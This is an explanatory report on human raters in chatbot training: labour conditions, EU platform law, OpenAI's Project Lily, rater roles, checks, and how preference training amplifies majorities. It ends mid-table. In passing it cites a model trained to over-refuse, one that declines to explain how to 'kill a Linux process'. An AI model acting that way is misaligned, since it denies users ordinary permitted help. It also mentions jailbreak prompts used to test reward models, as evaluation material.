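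The vendor Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing topics and lets them stop a task at any time, and that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. But SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a 2025 investigation in which workers labelling data for Scale AI in the Philippines reported earning less than the legal minimum. Both claims could be true if the company counts only time spent on tasks and the workers count the whole day.

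### Haste, expertise and the quality of ratings

When tasks are timed, raters who work carefully can earn less. A Telus worker gave the example of checking whether a YouTube video breaks the rules. The video might last three hours, but the rater is allotted five minutes and paid only for those five. Anyone who spends ten minutes on it halves their hourly wage. On some Outlier projects, the task expires at the time limit and the rater is paid nothing.

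Working slowly helps less when a rater lacks expertise. Google used to encourage raters to skip answers if they lacked "critical expertise" in the subject, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. If a well-organised medical answer recommends a useless treatment, a rater with no medical knowledge can mark only the organisation, and will probably mark it highly. A contractor in Arkansas recently rated an answer that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and knew that the claim was false, but another rater might not have. Andrew Lauzon, one of GlobalLogic's super raters, said that managers told staff who didn't know something to ask Gemini instead of researching it. A rating made that way partly repeats a model's opinion.

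The damage this does depends on the kind of mistake. In the earlier example, careful raters prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four. If half the raters hurry and click at random, A still wins 62.5 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model learns the right order but with a smaller gap between the scores. If the hurried half always choose B because it looks more thorough, A wins only 37.5 percent and the reward model learns the wrong order. More ratings would reduce the noise from random clicking but would not correct for a shortcut that many raters share.

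It is unknown which of these is closer to the truth, because almost all the evidence is testimony. Raters know about the timers first-hand, but they seldom see what happens to the model afterwards, and those who spoke to a union had reasons to stress the harm. The SlashGear writer, who has no union campaign to support, says the time per task was too short for a considered result, but also points out that raters are only one part of testing and training. According to UCLA Anderson Review, American legislators have warned AI companies in a letter that poor conditions risk undermining accuracy and introducing bias, but the letter does not measure the effect.

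A proper test would have similar raters judge the same chatbot answers under different time limits, with specialists checking the results. Researchers would then train a reward model on each set of ratings and compare the models. The Tavistock researchers could make their comparison because they had access to both pits and their output. Vendors are in the best position to run a similar comparison for ratings, since they set the timers and already score raters on control tasks, which Telus does every week.

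### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find jobs through digital platforms and could strengthen the position of some raters. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which relays a survey by EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive. By late November eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). The European Commission can now take late countries to court, and the court may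 fine them.

Public discussion of the directive is mostly about couriers and taxi drivers, but its definition also takes in online work. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a business counts as a platform if it organises paid work by individuals at a customer's request, does so at least partly by electronic means, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The business can be based anywhere, but the work has to take place in the EU. A rater in Milan who gets timed tasks from an American platform would therefore probably qualify. One in Nairobi or Texas would not, even if Europeans use the chatbot every day. (The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026 that could help raters elsewhere, in countries that ratify it.)

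The directive presumes that the people it covers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, whatever their contract says. The platform then has to prove otherwise, as Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains, and automated monitoring is among the facts that count. Strict timers might therefore help a rater's case, while a professional who writes tasks for Mercor and chooses her own hours could find it harder to show control. The presumption does not help raters who are already employees of an outsourcing firm.

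The rules on automated management may be more useful to raters than the presumption. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest those decisions. A rater suspended like the Outlier worker could then demand that a person look at the case. But in most member states, raters cannot rely on these rights against a private company until there is a national law.

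## How instructions and checks shape the ratings

A rater's score depends partly on what the company asked for and how it checks the work. In Project Lily, a recent example, OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the technology site 404 Media, draws on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on the project.

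### Project Lily

Contractors pick a task from a dashboard and read a user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation. They write a summary of what they think the user wanted, then critique several ChatGPT replies and score them from 1 to 7, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

The dashboard sometimes shows contractors a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for before, in some cases with a hint of where they live. This summary affects the scores because the best reply depends on what the contractor thinks the person wants. Someone who writes "I've decided to quit my job and sell candles" may want congratulations, a business plan or a second opinion.

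Under OpenAI's guide, replies should be helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The guide discourages flattery, emojis, patronising language and replies in which ChatGPT talks as if it were human. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives "I found some information" as an example of acceptable wording, and "as a chef, I like to..." and "I know what that's like" as examples of unacceptable wording. A contractor who finds "I know what that's like" comforting is still supposed to mark it down, so the score reflects OpenAI's taste except where the guide leaves the judgement to the contractor.

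Although the guide mentions accuracy, the contractors don't grade it beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so a high Lily score is weak evidence that a reply was correct. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably grades accuracy. One contractor said the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other, so the same reply might get a different score a month later. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of the investigation, the leaked material doesn't identify the model OpenAI is training this way.

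Contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it first runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but it admits the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

The setting that permits this review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Turning it off doesn't withdraw earlier conversations. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After 404 Media published its article, OpenAI pointed to a help page that mentions human review to "improve model performance". The notice was easy to miss, but Tom's Hardware found that it had been public for at least two years.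 Anthropic told 404 Media that people also review Claude conversations, but only those of users who have opted in.

### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have, called extension, evidence and authority. A contractor who marks down a response for using an emoji because OpenAI dislikes emojis has a different role from a pharmacist who marks down a response for giving the wrong dose.

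In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. Raters try to choose as the designers would, so the designers have no reason to keep a rating they think is wrong.

Raters who provide evidence know something the designers don't, such as the right dose of a medicine or what a community finds offensive. Designers can still disagree with them, but it would be irrational to ignore what they say.

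Raters with authority get to decide because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a representative group whose decisions bind the company even when it disagrees. A single person chosen at random wouldn't have this authority, and the company would probably have to agree to the arrangement first.

Coyne derives different rules for choosing, instructing and checking raters in each case:

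| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other raters |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare with other raters |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable |
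| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable |

If a community is split over a joke, a representative sample of its members will be split too. A company that dropped raters for disagreeing with the majority would lose part of what it wanted to find out.

Coyne thinks raters should have different roles for different questions. He would let a company set its chatbot's tone, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. For drug doses, he recommends evidence from people who know the facts, and for offensive language, evidence about community standards. He thinks raters with authority should decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. He therefore recommends separate ratings for separate qualities. By this standard, OpenAI was entitled to tell the Lily contractors what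 tone to reward, but it would be a mistake to treat the same 1-to-7 score as evidence about facts.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. He quotes OpenAI's researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and, by proxy, to the company's. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants by comparing their rankings with the researchers' own and scoring their sample answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI used a flexible cutoff of 75 percent agreement with the researchers.

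Hiring only raters who usually agree with the researchers changes the training data, even if every rater is honest and careful. Suppose the researchers always prefer the shorter of two answers. Half the applicants choose the shorter one 80 percent of the time, and the other half choose it 60 percent of the time. If the company hires everyone, the shorter answer wins 70 percent of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. If it hires only people who agree with the researchers more than 75 percent of the time, the shorter answer wins 80 percent of comparisons and the gap is 1.39. With β at 0.5, a model that gave shorter and longer answers equally often before training would then give the shorter one 84 percent of the time in the first case and 94 percent in the second.

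The screening also weakens OpenAI's test of its reward models on raters whose choices were not used to train them. Those raters went through the same hiring process, so their choices are limited evidence about the preferences of people OpenAI would have rejected.

Coyne finds some inconsistencies in the project. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify speech that is sensitive for different groups, which suggests it wanted their knowledge as well as their obedience. It also told raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One rater might apply company policy, another their own view, and a third what they believed the public thought, and all three judgements would go into one reward model.

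The question about sensitive speech may be less inconsistent than Coyne thinks. He accepts that designers can want raters to follow a standard from outside the company, and that they should then choose people who know it. OpenAI's researchers might have wanted raters who could spot insults that the researchers themselves would miss.

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because it was testing training techniques and did not want to prescribe what the words meant. The raters, many of them hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn.

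Anthropic selected raters by their writing, on the conjecture that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges. It reviewed the writing of its most productive raters, about 20 people who had supplied roughly 80 percent of the data, and kept working with the ones whose writing it liked. It didn't screen for agreement with its researchers, and later found that the raters' choices matched the researchers' only about 63 percent of the time.

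Coyne counts this as evidence, since Anthropic relied on the raters' own understanding of the words. But twenty people chosen for their writing are a narrow source of evidence about harm. Anthropic did tell them that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were also honest, though it did not expect them to check many facts. Coyne adds that the company made their judgement less independent by discussing hard cases with them in a Slack channel. In their account of the data collection, Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to keep pay fair and hear about problems, so it is unclear how much it influenced the raters' choices.

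Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues extend Miceli and Posada's point about dependent workers to deliberately vague questions like these in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They argue that raters still have an incentive to give the answers they expect their mostly American employers to want. Anthropic probably weakened this incentive by not selecting raters for agreement, but it still decided whom to keep.

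### Are companies hiding behind their raters?

Coyne's most serious charge is about how companies describe their use of raters. A company that says it deferred to experts, or to a representative public, seems to share the blame with them when an answer does harm. But if it picked raters who agreed with it and overruled the rest, it made the decision itself and is still mostly responsible. Coyne calls this mismatch between what a company says and what it did "misattribution", and compares it to "agency laundering", a term from the ethics of information technology.

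The two 2022 projects are poor examples of laundering. OpenAI's researchers stated whose preferences they were serving. Bai and colleagues explained how they chose their raters and did not claim that the raters spoke for the public. Coyne calls the inconsistencies he found minor, and he presents laundering as a risk without accusing either company of it.

OpenAI's later documents also count against the charge. The company intended the first public draft of its rules for models, the *Model Spec* (2024), partly as guidelines for raters, and said it had based some of the draft on documents already in use for RLHF. A 2025 version of the *Model Spec* lists transparency about "how we shape model behavior" among the company's aims. It is hard to read that as blaming the raters. But OpenAI has been less open about how contractors apply its principles. The Lily guides, which turn such principles into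 scores, became public only through a leak.

The charge is more convincing against looser claims about "human values". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues write that companies and researchers often claim that RLHF makes models conform to human values, though the examples they quote come from research papers. People who hear this claim probably don't picture contractors checking replies against a company's rules on details such as emoji use.

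Google has played down its raters' influence. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes Google as saying that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The word "directly" leaves open the possibility that staff change a model after seeing poor ratings. Even so, Google can't easily blame its raters for what a model does after describing their role this way.

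### When the principles conflict

Most people would agree that a chatbot should be helpful, honest and harmless. But an answer can do well on one of these and badly on another, so someone has to decide which matters more.

Anthropic settled part of this conflict itself by collecting judgements about help and harm in separate tasks, so raters did not have to weigh one against the other. In one task, raters asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which was then treated as the worse of the two. The balance between help and harm depended on how Anthropic combined the two datasets, which contained about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

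Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Training on a mixture of both worked, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. The researchers regretted asking raters to choose the more harmful reply, because this steered the conversations towards bad behaviour and gave the model few examples of handling a dangerous request well. They advised other developers to have raters mostly choose the better reply.

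Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe several conflicts that remain even when raters understand their instructions:

- Caution can make a chatbot useless. A model trained too hard to avoid harm might refuse to explain how to "kill a Linux process", which just means stopping a program on a computer.
- A comparison can only identify the less harmful of two answers. If both are bad, one of them still wins.
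- Friendly language can mislead. "I'm sorry" makes a conversation feel natural, but it also suggests that the chatbot has feelings.

OpenAI seems to have had something like the last conflict in mind when it told the Lily contractors to give lower ratings to replies that say "I know what that's like". But it also wants replies to be "appropriately warm", so the contractors have to decide when warmth becomes pretending to be a person.

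Longer rulebooks don't remove the problem. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reports that the newest version has five core values and that they often conflict. They include following people's intent, minimising harm and supporting people's freedom to act. If a healthy adult asks for a very strict diet, intent and freedom favour writing the plan, while the risk of harm favours a warning or a gentler plan.

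The company decides how to prioritize the values when its guide ranks them. Otherwise, the rater decides, or a manager does if the rater asks. Coyne thinks that even raters with real authority should not necessarily have unlimited discretion, and cites *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, on this point. Such limits are hard to enforce because the training data don't show whether a score of 3 came from the guide, the manager or the rater.

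### Checking the raters

Companies can check raters' work in several ways. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes inspection by experts as the industry's standard method. Companies can also slip in items with known answers or measure how often raters agree with one another.

These checks work well when there is a right answer. Liu and colleagues assume that a rater answers some items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. Suppose a company tests two raters on 20 items with obvious answers, and one is careful on every item while the other always tosses a coin. The careful rater gets all 20 right, and the coin-tosser averages ten. If the pass mark is 18, the coin-tosser has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing.

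Preferences are harder to check. Suppose all 20 items are like the earlier example, where careful raters choose answer A three times out of four, and the company's expert always chooses A. A careful rater now matches the expert 15 times on average, while a coin-tosser still matches ten times. With a pass mark of 13, the company would fail about 10 percent of careful raters and pass about 13 percent of coin-tossers. A stricter mark would catch more coin-tossers but would also remove more careful raters for sometimes preferring B.

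Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. In the simplest version, the company shows someone the same pair of answers twice. A careful person with settled tastes chooses the same answer both times, while someone choosing at random does so only half the time. This check doesn't require a right answer, so it suits the roles in which Coyne rules out comparing a rater's choices with those of designers or other raters. But someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would pass every time.

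The company can't see how much effort went into each rating, so inspection matters more if it affects pay. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for raters whose checked work passes a threshold with a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculate how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it saw quality perfectly. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the steady bonus and to 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus. Checking four times as many items cuts the shortfall to a quarter under the steady bonus, but only to about half under the threshold bonus. Contested items reveal less about a rater's effort, so the company has to check more of them.

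These results depend on the check measuring the right thing. If the bonus depends on agreeing with a company expert, raters earn more by guessing what the expert thinks, even if they were hired to give independent evidence.

### Contractors who used AI or chose badly on purpose

Some companies also pay contractors to review other contractors' work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects look for people who secretly use AI to do their rating work. The signs include repetitive wording, frequent dashes and suspiciously fast work.

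Reviewers must not use AI detectors, which are unreliable according to their instructions, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also must not tell people why they are suspected of using AI, because that would help cheats avoid detection. But a contractor whose own writing happens to resemble AI's then has little information to use in their defense.

Cox spoke to three contractors who had worked on OpenAI projects, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts ban language models for this work and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

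The practice is not new. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warned in 2024, citing journalism from the year before, that badly paid raters might hand their work to language models, so that a model's preferences would pass for human ones. The usual checks may not catch it. A good chatbot will get most items with obvious answers right, and it may be as consistent as a careful person. (Training on a model's own output can also make models worse over time.)

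A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating answers.

One saboteur would probably do little harm in a large project. If 1 percent of the comparisons come from someone who always picks B, A's share falls from 75 to 74.25 percent, and the score gap the reward model learns falls from 1.10 to 1.06. At 10 percent the gap would be 0.73, compared with 0.97 if the same people had clicked at random. A saboteur could do more harm in a project like Anthropic's, where the busiest 20 raters each supplied about 4 percent of the data on average. A saboteur who recognised the test items could also answer those properly and spoil the rest.

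These accounts don't show how common either problem is. OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to one internal document. One of Cox's sources said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 20 people or 500. The sources are anonymous because their employers don't allow them to speak to the press, and people who contact a reporter may have had unusual experiences. The story about sabotage comes from one person describing their own behaviour. Mercor's statement confirms that dismissals happen but gives no number. Even a full count of dismissals would include anyone wrongly accused and miss everyone who wasn't caught, and it wouldn't show how many of the dismissed contractors' ratings had already been used in training.

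## What a rating measures and what averaging does to disagreement

Even raters who don't cheat, sabotage or click at random might not have settled opinions about the answers they compare. Survey researchers have known for about sixty years that people often answer questions without already having an opinion, yet developers usually treat a rating as a record of a preference the rater already had.

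### Answers without a settled opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change sharply when "I don't know" is an option. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this research to chatbot ratings. A rater who has to score "You're welcome!" out of 100 may also have no opinion and answer anyway.

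In other cases people form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference in 1995. Wording affects their answers, so people respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate. The type of question matters too, since people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score. A company that asks for scores from 1 to 7 could therefore reach a different conclusion about which response people prefer than one that asks for comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues still accept that choosing A in 75 percent of contexts can be a weak preference worth training on.

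Raters may also have firm opinions but read the question differently. "Helpful" might mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Asking each rater twice wouldn't reveal this, because they would interpret the word the same way both times. Anthropic let its 2022 raters interpret "helpful" for themselves, so some may have disagreed about the word rather than about what they valued. If so, the company would need to clarify the question rather than add raters.

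### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). *PluriHarms* deliberately used mostly borderline prompts.

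Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36 percent) were inconsistent. In PRISM, the main result is 136 of 683 (20 percent), but an appendix that counts a much larger pool of pairs gives 55 percent, so it is hard to say how common inconsistency is there.

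The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of unreliability. All 673 judgements concern seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts differ in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares students' grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps. Raters scored the second about 23 points higher on average, which seems reasonable.

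The other three pairs make essentially the same request in different words, and their scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

PRISM provides a stricter test, because some people scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where these scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as errors, such as not reading the reply. They thought the remaining case was a genuine view that had not yet settled.

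These proportions describe only the 44 contradictions, not ratings in general. The researchers judged cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Context might explain some of the others, since PRISM's scores come from whole conversations and a reply can suit one conversation better than another. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation, that raters weren't paying attention, because the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks.

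### Does removing inconsistent raters remove legitimate views?

In the paper's headline result, removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. The paper's detailed results suggest smaller effects.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

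For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority's view, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent of the prompts, which may be where the headline figure comes from, but 11 of those changes came from keeping the less consistent raters. A change on 11 percent of prompts is still substantial, though the share would probably be smaller among prompts that weren't chosen for being borderline.

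The consistent raters also tended to judge prompts more harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65). A company that removed inconsistent raters would therefore mostly lose lenient ones. This would help if their leniency came from carelessness, but not if it was a considered view.

It is hard to tell which, because the filter doesn't use repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy, then compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. By this measure, someone who gives about 90 to anything involving children counts as consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a question about bedtime and 90 to a request for help with abuse looks inconsistent and also has a lower average. So the filter may partly be separating people who judge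 by topic from people who judge case by case.

Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, so a filter that removes raters might silence particular groups. Ghafouri and colleagues tested for this and found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. This is reassuring about groups, but a filter could still exclude opinions by removing the most lenient people of every kind, even if the share of liberals stayed the same.

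They acknowledge that excluding raters "may discard valid signal along with noise", and suggest instead giving doubtful ratings less weight and reviewing flagged raters before removing anyone. They say it is an open question whether filtering improves the reward model at all. They also recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeated items seem a much better basis for a filter than variation within themes, because a rater who sees the same item again has less reason to change the score.

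### Raters' temporary states

A person with settled opinions may still rate differently after a bad week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and delay any advice. Models trained on their choices would do the same, especially with users in distress.

The paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no new data. Most of the evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderation and the labelling of harmful text, as at Sama, and much less is known about people who compare answers. The pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of one open model, from successive stages of its training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot could not show that raters' states caused any differences between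 the versions. Showing this would require either records of individual raters' work, which companies keep private, or a controlled experiment.

Their calculations are useful even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong. Suppose raters would otherwise be evenly split between a comforting reply and another one, but a fifth of the comparisons come from strained people, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall split becomes 53 to 47 in its favor. Collecting more comparisons won't remove the extra 3 points, as with any shortcut that many raters share.

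Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among chatbot raters.

### Agreement and chance

Companies more often measure whether different raters agree with each other. The rate was about 73 percent for OpenAI's InstructGPT raters, and about 63 percent between raters and researchers in Anthropic's 2022 project. (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 37 percent as the rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset from that project. This looks like the same figure, though it compared raters with researchers.)

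These percentages sound better than they are, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. With two equally popular options, 73 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63 percent gives 0.26. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to drop any category in their study whose kappa isn't above 0.6. Exceeding 0.6 with two equally popular options would take more than 80 percent agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Two people who each flag 10 percent of replies at random will agree 82 percent of the time, but their kappa is 0.

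A low kappa doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of raters always prefer answer A and 40 percent always prefer answer B. Two raters picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Now suppose instead that raters have no settled view and each chooses A 60 percent of the time. Two raters will again agree 52 percent of the time. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two cases, because only 52 percent of the second group would repeat their choice. But the reward model receives the same data in both cases.

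### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

Suppose the earlier prompt, from someone who has decided to quit their job and sell candles, gets two answers. Answer A congratulates them and answer B offers a second opinion. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score above B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

If the model starts out giving A and B equally often and β, the strength of the penalty for changing, is 0.1, the best solution multiplies the odds of A by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1), which is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. The model then gives A about 98 percent of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred B.

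Slocum and colleagues prove that, in general, training raises each answer's share of support to the power of 1/β. They report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. With an 80 to 20 split and a β of 0.1, the majority's answer would appear 99.9999 percent of the time at the training optimum, though actual training may stop short of it.

Setting β to 1 would preserve the 60/40 split, but only if the model started out giving A and B equally often. A model that originally gave A 99 percent of the time would end up giving it 99.3 percent of the time, despite the 40 percent who preferred B. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and reports finding it in experiments on two small models.

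Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control the variety of a model's answers separately from how closely the model stays to its starting point. In principle, the model's answers can then match the proportions in which raters were divided. In their experiments, the approach worked best at a setting between the usual method and an exact match, possibly because some of the variation in the ratings was error.

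### When the majority should win

A chatbot should not necessarily match the raters' split. If 60 percent of users prefer A, as the raters did, a model that gives A 98 percent of the time will give about 60 percent of users the answer they prefer, compared with 52 percent for a model that gives A 60 percent of the time. So if the chatbot knows nothing about the user and everyone cares equally, the majority's answer is the better choice. But the same people will almost never get the answer they prefer, which the chatbot could often avoid by asking users what kind of answer they want.

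The case for following the majority is much stronger on questions of fact. If A and B are two doses of a medicine, everybody wants the correct one, and if that is A, the 40 percent who chose B are mistaken. With 101 raters who each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, provided their errors are independent. Training that turns a modest majority into near certainty then does what the company wants. But if a common myth lowers each rater's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time, and adding raters will lower that figure further.

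*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that a reward model will usually rank answers by their average value to people if people's valuations vary randomly and in the same pattern for every answer. This condition fails when a particular answer matters far more to some people than to others.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80 percent of the total and each loses one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 3.2 units per user. But 80 percent of the comparisons would favour leaving it out. If β is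 0.1 and the chatbot was equally likely to mention or omit the grant before training, it would afterwards mention it in about one in a million conversations.

More comparisons can't fix this, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proposes measuring the loss by dividing the best average benefit a model could have achieved by the average benefit it delivers.

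### What happens with three answers

With more than two answers, the majority doesn't always win either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A. Without C, A would have scored highest. The staff who decide which answers raters see can therefore change the result without changing any ratings.

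Raters could also change the result by lying. If A's supporters pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win.

In this example, a single score per answer can't describe the raters' choices, because it puts B above A even though most raters chose A over B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model that fits each individual may not fit the population.

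### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income or interpretation of "helpful". They propose training the reward model to predict a distribution of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts an average and a spread. If some raters love an answer and others hate it, the model can predict a wide spread, whereas an ordinary reward model would give the answer only a middling score.

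They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, without labeling which were which. When they trained the average-and-spread version on helpfulness alone, differences between the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 77 percent for harmlessness alone and 53 percent for the mixture. So the method detected that the mixed data was missing some information.

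The reward models then scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. One reply in each pair was safe. In the last row of the table, each reply's score is taken from near the bottom of its range (the first percentile), so a reply does badly if some of the data count strongly against it.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
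|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
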